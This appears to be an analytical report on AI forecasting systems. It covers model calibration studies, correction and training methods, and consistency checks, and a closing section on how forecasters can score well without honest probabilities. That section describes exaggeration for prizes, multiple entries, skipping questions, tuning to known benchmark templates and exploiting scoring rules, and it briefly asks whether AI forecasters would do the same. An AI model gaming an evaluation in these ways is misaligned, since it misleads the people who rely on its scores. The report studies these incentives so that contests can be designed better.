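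Longer records are more persuasive. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* quotes an earlier Financial Times analysis in which superforecasters were 30% more accurate than futures markets on average in 2024 and 2025. But the Federal Reserve schedules only eight meetings a year, so two full years contain 16 decisions, and the analysis can have covered only about 14. If most of those were nearly settled in advance, the comparison depends on the few that weren't.

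Good Judgment also cites the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures prices suddenly implied a much higher chance that the Federal Reserve would stop raising rates. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right. Good Judgment argues that an AI anchored to market trackers cannot avoid following an overreaction like this. The criticism is fair for systems that follow prices closely, but developers can build systems that use prices without always following them. Cassi's system also uses market prices, and its forecasts on ForecastBench were more accurate than those prices.

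### Start-ups' reported trading gains

Some developers point to money they have made. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports conversations at a prediction market conference. One start-up founder said that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another reported beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rises or falls, and Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. The blog's author believes them but notes that the stock market result could be luck.

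The first claim would be hard to explain by luck alone. Turning $35 into $2 million means multiplying the money by about 57,000, or doubling it every 13 days. If every bet is fair, a gambler's chance of doing that is at most 1 in 57,000, whatever the betting strategy.

But the evidence for the gain is a founder's claim, reported by a blogger, with no published list of trades. Founders also need to attract investors, and those whose systems lost money have less reason to discuss their losses at a conference. It is unclear whether anyone added money to the account along the way, which would make the growth much less remarkable.

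Even an audited profit of that size might not come from good probabilities. A program can make money without forecasting, by reading an announcement a few seconds before other traders or by buying a contract on Kalshi and selling the same one for more on Polymarket. To show that its system is calibrated, a start-up would need to publish the probability the system gave for every market it considered, including those where it decided not to bet, along with the time of each forecast and the market price at that time.

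## How well calibrated models are, and what improves it

Most scores in tournaments and market comparisons combine calibration with discrimination. Two studies from late 2025 also measured calibration separately, both on questions from Kalshi, and they seem to disagree. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that every model was overconfident. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* found that leading models were better calibrated than the market. The models had much less information in Nel's test, and Nel's scoring also seems to contain an error.

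### Published calibration curves

Nel gave five models 300 questions that resolved in October and November 2025, after the models' stated cutoffs. The models had no search tools. Each answered yes or no and then gave its confidence that the answer was yes. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.5:

| Average forecast | Questions | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36 | 19% |
| 15% | 32 | 19% |
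| 25% | 42 | 33% |
| 36% | 31 | 35% |
| 44% | 36 | 33% |
| 57% | 34 | 35% |
| 64% | 29 | 72% |
| 75% | 24 | 54% |
| 85% | 16 | 69% |
| 95% | 20 | 70% |

Claude's forecasts were too extreme at both ends. The jump from 35% to 72% in the middle is probably mostly chance, since those rows have only about 30 questions each. The calibration error was 0.12, roughly twice what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get by chance with this many questions. Claude's Brier score of 0.227 was slightly better than the 0.24 it would have scored by always forecasting the base rate.

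Nel reports a much larger calibration error of 0.395 for GPT-5.2, but most of it appears to come from misreading the model's answers. GPT-5.2 often answered no, yet only one of its 300 confidence figures was below 50%. It seems to have given its confidence in whichever answer it chose, while the scoring treated that number as the probability of yes. A "no" with 90% confidence would then be scored as a 90% forecast that the event would happen.

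The published numbers fit this explanation. GPT-5.2's average confidence was about 80%, 40% of the events happened, and the difference is the reported error. Nel also reports that 28% of GPT-5.2's answers with over 90% confidence were wrong, whereas the calibration table implies 66%.

It is fairer to compare each model's average confidence in its own answer with how often that answer was right. (A 5% forecast counts here as 95% confidence in "no".)

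| Model | Reported calibration error | Average confidence | Answers correct | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.298 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.395 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 |

All five models were still overconfident, though chance could account for Claude's gap.

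In Prophet Arena, the models read recent news and current market prices before forecasting. Claude Sonnet 4 had a calibration error of 0.041, GPT-5 0.042 and Grok 4 0.043, compared with 0.069 for the market prices. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest calibration error of the 23 models and was almost always right when its forecast was below 10% or above 90%. Weaker models had calibration errors of up to 0.2.

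A model can have a lower calibration error than the market and still be a worse forecaster. Llama 4 Scout's calibration error was only 0.060, but its Brier score was 0.219, worse than the market's 0.187. The leading models did better than the market well before an event and worse in the last few hours, when traders react faster to news. Sports made up 76% of the events, but the pattern of results held when the researchers gave other subjects more weight.

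The two studies used different models and questions, so their results don't show how much news and prices improve calibration. But a model forecasting without recent information has more opportunity to be overconfident.

### Whether more reasoning helps

Nel concludes that extended reasoning harms calibration, because GPT-5.2 ran on its highest reasoning setting and had the worst reported error. The second table gives little support for this, since GPT-5.2 is not the worst there. Comparing different companies' models also can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

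Metaculus provides a better comparison, because it ran two models with and without a high reasoning setting in spring 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average peer score was 8.9 with the setting and 6.2 without it, and GPT-5.2's was 8.6 with it and 6.5 without it. A gain of 2.5 points is equivalent to giving the actual outcome a probability of 61.5% instead of 60%. The intervals for the scores with and without the setting overlap, and peer scores measure overall accuracy rather than calibration alone, so it remains unclear whether reasoning improves calibration.

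### Platt scaling

If a model's errors follow a stable pattern, a developer can correct its forecasts without changing the model. The usual method is Platt scaling:

corrected forecast = σ(a × logit(p) + b).

Here logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) is the logarithm of the odds, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns log odds back into a probability. If a is above 1, forecasts move away from 50%, and if it is between 0 and 1, they move towards 50%. The number b shifts all forecasts up or down. The developer picks the a and b that give the best log score on resolved questions, then applies them to new ones.

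The top and bottom rows of Claude's table allow a rough example. Events with an average forecast of 5.4% happened 19.4% of the time, and those with an average of 94.6% happened 70% of the time. In log odds, −2.86 should become −1.42 and 2.86 should become 0.85:

−2.86a + b = −1.42 and 2.86a + b = 0.85, which gives a = 0.40 and b = −0.29.

A forecast of 75% has log odds of 1.10. The correction turns this into 0.40 × 1.10 − 0.29 = 0.15, or 54%, which matches the share of events in Claude's 75% row that happened. The match is partly luck, because the same correction turns 64% into 49%, but 72% of the events in the 64% row happened. A proper fit would use all the forecasts and be tested on other questions.

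Platt scaling keeps forecasts in the same order as long as its slope, a, is positive, so it can improve calibration but not discrimination. When Metaculus applied it to bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025, the average Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The improvement on yes-or-no questions is the same as would come from removing a systematic error of about 13 percentage points from every forecast.

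Some newer systems seem to need less correction. Murphy found no clear gain from Platt scaling for an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. With Kimi K2.5, Platt scaling added 1.5 points to the Brier Index when the model had no market prices and 0.7 when it had them. Murphy also tried moving forecasts towards 50% when repeated runs disagreed, but the best setting was no adjustment. Cassi also left its final forecasts uncorrected.

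A correction designed for one system can harm another. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested a fixed correction with a = √3 and b = 0. It comes from an earlier forecasting system whose developers thought language models hedge, giving forecasts too close to 50%. The correction turns 70% into 81%, which improves the Brier score only if events forecast at 70% happen more than about 76% of the time. It worsened the Brier score of GPT-5.1 with web search by 1.7%, so that system probably wasn't hedging much.

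### Capping extreme forecasts

Capping is a simpler correction that changes only the most extreme forecasts. If a bot lowers every 99% forecast to 95%, then under Metaculus's log-based scores it loses 4 points each time the event happens and gains 161 each time it doesn't. The cap raises the bot's total score if more than 2.5% of those events don't happen.

In fall 2025, Metaculus surveyed 39 bot developers, 29 of whom had won prizes. Among the winners, capping forecasts had a correlation of 0.48 with tournament score, and 47% of the top 15 did it, compared with 29% of the lower half. This doesn't show that capping improved the scores, because developers who cap their forecasts may also be more careful in other ways.

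The correlation also disappeared in the next survey, in spring 2026, when Metaculus compared 33 features of bots with their scores. The correlation with score was −0.03 for capping and −0.30 for deliberately moving forecasts away from 50%. None of the 33 correlations was significant after correction for the number of tests.

### Training on outcomes under five scoring rules

Platt scaling and capping adjust only a model's final probability, but training can change how the model arrives at it. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of scoring rule matters when the score is the training reward. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B five times, changing only the scoring rule.

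The training set contained 7,076 resolved yes-or-no questions about news events, with forecasts made 7 to 90 days ahead. Each question came with summaries of articles published before the forecast date. Another 965 questions, of which 28.5% resolved yes, formed the test set.

For each training question, the model produced eight forecasts, each with its own reasoning. The software scored each forecast against the outcome and subtracted the average score of the eight. Training then made reasoning that led to above-average scores more likely and reasoning that led to below-average scores less likely.

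The five scoring rules were the Brier score, the log score, the spherical score and two from the beta family, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8). The spherical score divides the probability p given to the outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²). The beta family lets the designer choose how much weight each decision threshold gets. Beta(2,8) puts about 23% of its weight on thresholds below 10%, compared with 10% for the Brier score. Beta(8,8) puts most of its weight near 50% and only about 0.003% below 10%, so distinguishing a 1% event from a 9% event barely improves a model's score.

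All five rules are strictly proper, but they differ in how much they reward a given improvement. Suppose an event happens and the model's forecasts were 60% and 80%. The better forecast's score beats the average of the two scores by 0.06 under the Brier score and by 0.14 under the log score. If the forecasts were 5% and 20%, the margins would be 0.13 and 0.69. The log score therefore gives far more relative weight to correcting forecasts that were confident and wrong.

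The standard version of this training method, which Levy describes, also divides each advantage by the spread of scores within the group. Turtel and colleagues left that step out because it can undermine a proper scoring rule. Suppose an event has a 65% chance of happening and the model makes two forecasts, 60% and 80%. The 80% forecast gets the better Brier score if the event happens, but its expected score is worse because it loses by more if the event doesn't happen. Dividing by the spread makes all wins and losses the same size, so training would favor the 80% forecast because it wins 65% of the time.

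The table shows the results on the 965 test questions. The second-to-last column gives the chance that the model assigned a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that didn't.

| Training reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Correct ordering | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 72.5% | 663 |
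| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 74.1% | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 75.1% | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 73.5% | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 73.7% | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 73.7% | 2,692 |

Always forecasting 28.5% would have scored 0.204. The original model beat that by 0.018, and training with the log or Brier score roughly doubled the improvement. Calibration varied much more than accuracy across the scoring rules used for training. Beta(8,8), which barely rewards accuracy for probabilities near 0% or 100%, produced the worst-calibrated trained model. That model also wrote the longest answers, so longer reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee good calibration.

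The trained models gave low probabilities far more often than the original did. Turtel and colleagues estimate that, under every scoring rule, more than half of the improvement came from correcting a general tendency to forecast too high or too low. Much of the benefit may therefore come from learning that most of these questions resolve no, which could hurt the model on question sets where yes is more common. For the rest of the improvement, the log-trained model gained more from reduced random variation, and the Brier-trained model gained more from better use of relevant information.

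Some of the differences between rules could be due to chance in training, so the researchers repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds each. The average Brier scores were 0.1651 for log and 0.1662 for Brier, which reversed their original order. Log was still better calibrated, with an average error of 0.043 against 0.066, although its worst run (0.063) was slightly worse than Brier's best (0.059). A perfectly calibrated forecaster would get an error of roughly 0.03 on this many questions by chance, so log's two best runs, at 0.031 and 0.034, had little measurable miscalibration.

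Taking the median of five forecasts improved accuracy for every version of the model but had little effect on calibration. For the original model, the Brier score fell from 0.187 for a single forecast to 0.179, but the calibration error fell only from 0.110 to 0.107, probably because all five forecasts were biased in the same direction.

Levy had less success using outcomes as a reward. A single outcome is a noisy signal because, as the 65% example shows, the worse forecast often scores better. To measure the effect of this noise, Levy took school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage chance. One model learned from the exact answers, and another learned only from a random yes or no drawn with that chance. In one run, the second model did nearly as well as the first. In another, with different random draws, it did little better than a model that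 learned only how to format its answers.

Levy then used market prices as the target on the 512 most heavily traded Polymarket questions. After training, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to the prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. This measures agreement with the market, not calibration against outcomes. The news summaries in the prompts may also have mentioned the price. Turtel and colleagues' results suggest that outcomes can work as a reward too, at least with thousands of questions and a model about 80 times larger.

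### Consistency checks

Fitting a correction or training on outcomes requires resolved questions, but consistency checks can reveal some errors before anything resolves. They test whether a model's forecasts of related events obey the rules of probability. For example, P(A) and P(not A) must sum to 1, and so must all the candidates' chances of winning an election. A candidate also can't be more likely to win by at least five points than by at least one point.

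*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test set with ten such rules. It also reports that the winner of Metaculus's bot tournament in late 2024 used related questions to improve its forecasts. For example, when the question was whether a country would have its first quarter of negative growth in the fall, the bot also prompted its model about the summer and the winter.

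A forecaster can pass these consistency checks and still be badly calibrated. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance and its opposite a 10% chance is consistent, even if such events hardly ever happen. But when a check fails, at least one of the forecasts must be wrong.

Correcting contradictory forecasts improves accuracy somewhat. If a model gives 40% to an event and 70% to its opposite, it has in effect given the event both 40% and 30%. Averaging these to get 35% improves on their average Brier score by 0.05² = 0.0025, whether or not the event happens.

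Removing a contradiction between forecasts of nested events can make one of the forecasts worse. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The smallest change that removes the contradiction sets both to 45%. Yuan and colleagues point out that if the true chances are 40% and 30%, this makes the first forecast wrong when it had been correct. But the total squared error still falls from 0.04 to 0.025, because the second forecast improves by more than the first worsens.

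Yuan and colleagues tried to identify which forecast is wrong by examining the reasons behind it. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions for each ForecastBench question, forming groups of about seven questions. GPT-5.1 searched the web and forecast each question separately, with written reasons. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, then read the whole group and revised every forecast. Its training reward combined the Brier score, consistency, and closeness to the original forecasts in roughly equal parts.

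On 1,587 questions from May to July 2026, the Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Violations of the consistency rules fell by 82% to 90%. The forecasts for an event and its opposite should sum to 100%, but the sum was typically off by about 22 percentage points before the revision and about 7 afterwards.

The researchers also removed parts of the method and tried simpler alternatives. In the table, negative numbers are improvements, and the last column covers sets of forecasts that should sum to 100%.

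| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| No reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Ten forecasts of the same question in place of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
| No written reasons | −2.7% | −82% |
| Simple average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest change that removes all contradictions | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 with instructions to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

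Rewarding consistency made the forecasts more consistent but not more accurate. GPT-5.1 removed every contradiction when told to, but its forecasts got worse. Most of the gain in accuracy depended on the trained model reading the written reasons. The full method's lead over a simple average of ten forecasts could be due to chance. Yuan and colleagues don't report calibration errors, so it isn't known how much of the improvement came from calibration.

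Prophet Arena found fewer problems with consistency. Most of the models it tested handled mutually exclusive and nested outcomes correctly, perhaps because they had to forecast all of an event's contracts.

### Whether calibration carries over to other questions

Good calibration on one kind of question doesn't guarantee it on another. On the 200 four-option quiz questions in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a calibration error of 0.059 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of 0.115. Yet Murphy found little to correct in forecasts from an agent that ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, although market prices may have helped the agent.

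*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports a more extreme failure, in which a model forecast whether it would settle each of 87 open conjectures. Its average forecast was 62%, but it settled only nine, about 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, much worse than the 0.093 it would have scored by forecasting 10% every time. The forecasts still had some value, because when a conjecture the model settled was compared with one it didn't, the settled one had the higher forecast 71% of the time. The model chose the conjectures itself, which probably made its overconfidence look worse, because it would tend to choose ones whose difficulty it had underestimated.

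Numeric questions are closer to ordinary forecasting than yes-or-no questions are. A tester can turn a question about next year's inflation into several yes-or-no questions, such as whether it will exceed 2%, 3% or 4%. Lee and colleagues note that training studies have mostly used yes-or-no questions, and leave open whether training directly on numbers would work better.

One way to test calibration on numeric questions is to ask for ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time and count how often they do. The 21 numeric questions that bots and professionals shared in spring 2026 are too few for this test. A bot whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 80% of the time would miss about four of the 21, but a perfectly calibrated bot would also miss four or more about 15% of the time.

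There is even less evidence on long-range questions. All of Nel's questions resolved within a period of 46 days, and the longest forecasts by Turtel and colleagues were made 90 days ahead. Consistency checks can already find some errors in longer forecasts. For example, if a model gives an event a 30% chance of happening by 2030 and a 25% chance by 2035, at least one of those probabilities must be wrong. But if the second figure were 40%, the forecasts would pass the check, and both could still be far too high.

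None of these studies measures calibration on conditional questions, such as whether a country's currency will collapse if its government falls. A tester can score such a forecast only if the condition is met. If the condition is met one time in five, collecting 80 scored forecasts takes about 400 questions. Testers can again check consistency without waiting for outcomes. If a model gives the government a 20% chance of falling, and the currency a 50% chance of collapsing if it does, the model should give a 10% chance to both happening.

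## How a forecaster can score well without honest probabilities

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, forecasters maximize their expected score on a fixed set of correctly resolved questions by reporting their honest probabilities. Real contests also have prizes, entry limits and rules for missing answers, and they sometimes resolve questions incorrectly. Any of these can make it advantageous to report different probabilities. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes many such problems on websites where people compete at forecasting. There is much less evidence that AI forecasters exploit these problems, but some of the distortions can arise unintentionally.

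### Prizes for first place

Suppose a forecasting contest held before an election has a hundred yes-or-no questions about the following year. The two candidates are equally likely to win. Each question has a 90% chance of resolving yes if one candidate wins and a 10% chance if the other wins. The honest forecast is therefore 50% on every question, which earns a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens.

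Another entrant forecasts 90% on every question. If the first candidate wins, the entrant's expected score is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. If the other wins, it is 0.1 × 0.1² + 0.9 × 0.9² = 0.73. The average of 0.41 is much worse than the honest forecaster's 0.25, but this entrant beats the honest forecaster half the time. If a third entrant forecasts 10% on every question, either that entrant or the one forecasting 90% will almost certainly come first, and the honest forecaster will come second.

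The log score has the same weakness. Paleka and colleagues work through a case in which the hidden event moves each question's probability only to two thirds or one third. The gambler who guesses the event correctly averages a log penalty of 0.64 per question, the honest forecaster 0.69, and the gambler who guesses wrong 0.87.

Sempere and Lawsen show that exaggeration can help a forecaster rank highly even when the questions are unrelated. They simulated a contest with five numeric questions, in which one entrant knew the exact probabilities behind each answer and 30 others made estimates that contained errors. When the informed entrant reported the true probabilities, that entrant reached the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting two of the five forecasts raised this to 17.3%. Sempere and Lawsen chose this distortion as the best of many they had simulated, so part of the gain is probably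 luck.

They also simulated ten yes-or-no questions. The entrants most likely to reach the top five were skilled forecasters who took the question closest to 50% and moved it to 0% or 100% at random. Equally skilled forecasters who answered honestly were the least likely of the four groups to reach the top five, behind even the unskilled ones. An honest forecaster's score is usually good but rarely extreme, and finishing at the top of a large field requires an extreme score. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) also questions the intuition that the winner of a large tournament is probably among its most accurate forecasters.

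Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022* (2023) gives a real example from a contest with 508 entrants and 71 yes-or-no questions. The winner, Ryan Kupyn, said he had chosen his answers to maximize his chance of winning. He thought other entrants were underrating the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine, and that an invasion would also affect inflation and asset prices. He therefore gave higher forecasts on all these questions than he would have given on each one alone. He thought he would have done much worse than the average entrant if Russia had not invaded, but to him "last place was no worse than second". The eighth-place entrant had written on his entry form that he was being overconfident on purpose.

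Paleka and colleagues are unsure whether language models do anything similar. To do so, a model that answers each question separately would have to assume the same election winner every time, but models often contradict themselves on related questions. Developers can still get the same result by accident. If they test ten versions of a model before an election and keep the one with the best score afterwards, they will probably keep one that happened to lean towards the winner, and its score will overstate how well it forecasts.

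Deliberate exaggeration doesn't seem to have helped bots in the spring 2026 FutureEval tournament, where those that moved their forecasts away from 50% did no better than others. The tournament had 297 questions on many subjects, which made a lucky gamble less likely to succeed.

More questions help only if they depend on different events. If the hundred questions were spread evenly over ten unrelated elections, the gambler would have to guess at least eight of the ten winners to beat the honest forecaster, and the chance of that is 5.5%. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with a new forecast date for each, so that no single election affects every period.

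Sempere and Lawsen suggest replacing fixed prizes with a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets. If entrants get 100 × (1 − Brier score) tickets, the honest forecaster in the single-election example always gets 75, while the gambler gets 91 or 27, an average of 59. In a large field, the honest forecaster then has the better chance of winning a prize.

A lottery can't remove the appeal of advertising first place. Sempere and Lawsen propose keeping the winners anonymous, but that would probably give AI companies less reason to enter. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, offer public recognition as one reason to take part.

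### Many entries from one developer

A developer can enter several versions of a system and publicize the best result. Suppose 20 entries are equally good and their Brier scores vary independently by chance, with a standard error of 0.01. The best of the 20 scores will on average be 1.87 standard errors better than the mean, so the top entry will look about 0.019 better than it is. This is nearly as large as the gap between the superforecasters and the best model in autumn 2025.

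With three entries, the best looks about 0.0085 better than a typical entry. The gap is also smaller when the entries answer the same questions, because they share much of their luck. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the gap for the best of 20 is about 0.009.

ForecastBench accepts at most three submissions from one email address, according to *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*. If that limit applies to each round, a developer could enter 78 versions in a year. Developers have to request access first, so the Forecasting Research Institute can check which addresses belong to the same team, but the public can't always check because some entries are anonymous. In July 2026, one anonymous entry also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, according to a footnote from the institute. Three entries from one company, Torchcast, held the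 top three places on the preliminary leaderboard.

Multiple entries can have a legitimate purpose. The *Belief-State* paper, for example, compares one model before and after extra training, with a separate entry for each version. But the number of attempts matters when judging the best result. Most of the Google DeepMind entries that were ahead of the superforecasters in March 2026 soon fell behind, as one would expect if people had noticed them partly because they were lucky.

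Contest organizers set different limits on entries. In 2024, Metaculus allowed one bot per person or team. Its rules for spring 2026 allowed one prize-eligible bot per user, and two bots with the Preseen name came second and fifth. ECMWF's *Submitting Forecasts*, the rules of a contest for AI weather models, allows three models per team.

Allowing only a few entries reduces the bias. The developer or organizer can remove it by picking the best entry on one set of questions and reporting that entry's score on a fresh set, as Metaculus does when it selects the bot team for FutureEval. Alternatively, the developer can name a main entry before any outcomes are known.

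A forecaster can also benefit from an extra account that forecasts badly. Suppose ten people all give 60% to an event with a 60% chance, so each expects a peer score of zero. One of them then opens a second account and forecasts 1%. This lowers the average that Metaculus compares the others with, so all ten now expect about 21 points. The cheat gains on everyone who skipped the question, but not on the other nine. Sempere and Lawsen describe this as a possibility but give no example of it happening. The tactic gives no advantage in a tournament where everyone answers the same questions.

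### Choosing which questions to answer

If a tester ranks forecasters by average Brier score, a forecaster can improve their rank by skipping uncertain questions. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster whose average is p(1 − p), with p below one half, should answer only questions whose probability is below p or above 1 − p. With an average of 0.09, which is 0.1 × 0.9, the forecaster should skip every question between 10% and 90%, even when they know the exact probability. A forecast between 30% and 70% would worsen that average whatever happened, because even the better outcome scores more than 0.3² = 0.09.

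Subtracting the crowd's score from a forecaster's changes which questions the forecaster gains by skipping. If the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster knows that it won't happen, saying 0% improves on the crowd's score by only 0.0025. A forecaster who beats the crowd by 0.02 on average would lower that average by answering.

Ranking by total score instead of average gives forecasters a reason to answer more questions. In spring 2026, two bots that answered 51 and 137 of FutureEval's 297 questions had average scores good enough for the top five, but Metaculus ranked them 41st and 21st by total score. The bots may have chosen which questions to answer, or they may have entered late or had technical problems.

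Total scores can also reward people for answering questions they know nothing about. Suppose three forecasters say 20%, 50% and 80%. Their Brier scores average 0.31 whether or not the event happens. A fourth person who does no research and enters the average forecast, 50%, scores 0.25, which is 0.06 better than their average score. One of the two researchers, then among Metaculus's top 50 forecasters, thought that a new user could reach the top 100 within months by copying the community's median on every question.

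Another approach is to require answers or fill in the missing ones. The fill-in value determines who benefits from leaving a blank. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), on a system that combines human and machine forecasts, gave each possible answer equal probability when a forecast was missing. *Learning to forecast* (2022), on a contest with targets such as wind speed, gave absentees 1.01 times the worst average score of any participant.

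| What a missing forecast gets | Where | When leaving a blank pays |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities (50% for yes or no) | *Hybrid Forecasting*; ForecastBench by August 2026 | The forecaster expects to do worse than a constant 50% |
| The market price | ForecastBench's original market questions | The market is more accurate than the forecaster |
| Another entrant's forecast | The contest on 2022 | That entrant is more accurate |
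| A peer score of zero | Metaculus tournaments | The forecaster expects to do worse than the others |
| Slightly worse than the worst score | *Learning to forecast* | Almost never |

In the forecasting contest about 2022, one of the two people listed in third place said he had skipped many questions on which he expected to be average or worse. According to Haakon Riekeles, the first person to enter, the contest filled every blank with Riekeles's forecast. Riekeles came fifth, so anyone who skipped a question was given the forecast of one of the best forecasters in the contest.

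Under ForecastBench's current rule, a system that does better than a constant 50% forecast on every kind of question gains nothing by skipping any. The harshest rule in the table also removes the incentive to skip, but it heavily penalizes a system that fails for technical reasons.

Forecasters can also take advantage of when a question closes. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, averaged a person's daily Brier scores over the time a question was open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening at the end of the first two weeks. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, but the question stays open for a year. A forecaster says p for two weeks and 0% afterwards. If the event happens, those two weeks are the question's whole life and count in full. If it doesn't, they count for only 2/52 of the score. The expected score is

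0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²,

which is lowest at p = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.0346), or 74%. The forecaster does best by saying 74% while believing 10%.

Sempere and Lawsen found a similar pattern on the site, where the forecast probability that Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021 started too high. They doubt that the forecasters did it deliberately. Good Judgment told them it knew of the flaw and had raised it during the IARPA tournaments, but other participants had voted against fixing it. The fix is to weight each day by the question's planned length, so that the first two weeks count for 2/52 in both cases. FutureEval and ForecastBench avoid the problem because they don't average daily scores.

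### Tuning to known question templates

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from public templates, which Paleka and colleagues list. For example, every question from the data source DBnomics asked whether the average temperature at a French weather station would be higher on one date than on an earlier one.

Suppose the first day is 5°C warmer than normal, the normal temperature is the same on both dates, and daily temperatures have a standard deviation of 3°C. The later day has about a 5% chance of being warmer than the first, because it would have to be more than 1.67 standard deviations above normal. A short program with a few decades of weather records could make this calculation for every station and date without a language model.

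The program's probabilities would be honest and probably well calibrated, but its score would not be evidence that it could also forecast a coup. Unlike gambling on an election, tuning to templates produces real accuracy, though only on a narrow set of questions.

Bastani and colleagues make it easy for developers to prepare. They allow any forecasting method, invite teams to practice on earlier question sets, and publish every team's forecasts a day after the deadline. Good Judgment says developers have every incentive to "teach to the test".

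The July 2026 results are consistent with this, because many more entries were ahead of the superforecasters on dataset questions than on market questions. But the entries came from different leaderboards, and the Forecasting Research Institute has another explanation, that language models are particularly good at looking up data and working out base rates. The scores alone can't show how much of the lead came from tuning.

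The institute plans to change its dataset questions. If some systems then score much worse on the new questions while their market scores hold steady, they were probably tuned to the old ones. The institute could also hold back a few new templates until the day of each round.

Metaculus writes more varied questions, but developers could still adjust a bot for particular ones. Under its 2024 rules, doing this for questions that were open or about to open counted as putting a human in the loop. Developers could test their bots on closed questions.

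### Wrong or disputed outcomes

Suppose a tester records a share η of outcomes the wrong way round, regardless of the question. An event with a true chance p enters the records as a yes in two ways. Either it happens and the tester gets it right, which has probability p(1 − η), or it doesn't happen and the tester gets it wrong, which has probability (1 − p)η. The chance of a recorded yes is therefore

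p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η = η + (1 − 2η)p.

A strictly proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting the probability that an event will be recorded as having happened. If each outcome has a 2% chance of being recorded wrongly, a forecaster who thinks the event has probability p gets the best expected score by reporting 0.02 + 0.96p.

| True chance of yes | Best report |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 1% | 3% |
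| 10% | 11.6% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 88.4% |
| 99% | 97% |
| 100% | 98% |

A forecaster who follows this table will look perfectly calibrated against the records but will overstate rare risks. If a dam has a 0.1% chance of failing, the forecast that scores best is about 2.1%, roughly 21 times the true probability.

Limiting extreme forecasts is a cruder version of the same adjustment. Paleka and colleagues calculate the best limits under the log score when true chances are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. For an error rate of η, the lower limit is 2η/(1 + 2η), or 3.8% when η is 2%. The limit is higher than 2% because it replaces every forecast from 0% to 3.8%, and events in that range are recorded as a yes 3.8% of the time on average. The gain here is only 0.0008 per question, but it would be larger on a benchmark with many nearly settled questions.

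Errors in recorded outcomes are common enough to matter. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for outcomes that a program looked up online, and note that rulings on Polymarket have repeatedly been mistaken or controversial. In the contest on 2022, an entrant pointed out errors after the organizers had sent the prize emails. For example, the organizers had recorded "no" for whether a Cabinet-level official would resign, but Eric Lander, a science adviser who had resigned, technically held that rank. The corrections changed third, fourth and fifth place, and moved some very confident entrants by dozens of places. Seven people placed in the top five in at least one version of the results, and the organizers gave prizes under both.

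The earlier surveys showed that some bot developers limit extreme forecasts. They may be correcting for overconfidence rather than for bad records, and both motives lead to the same forecasts.

Organizers can check outcomes twice and drop disputed questions before anyone sees the scores. Metaculus left questions with resolution problems out of its comparison of bots and professionals. Under its competition rules, Metaculus generally won't change prizes if it later corrects an outcome, which gives entrants certainty but lets some errors stand (Metaculus, 2025). A tester who knows the error rate could also apply the formula to the forecasts before scoring them, so that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the true chance.

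### Influence on prices and events

A tester who judges forecasts against market prices assumes that nobody has distorted those prices. Sempere and Lawsen recount a case from PredictIt, a political betting site. In July 2017, a group called Delphi Analytica published a poll in which the singer Kid Rock led Senator Debbie Stabenow of Michigan. The contract on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before ending the day at 70. The political scientist Michael McDonald believed the poll was fake and that its makers mainly wanted attention, with betting profits as a second motive. The group denied trying to move the market.

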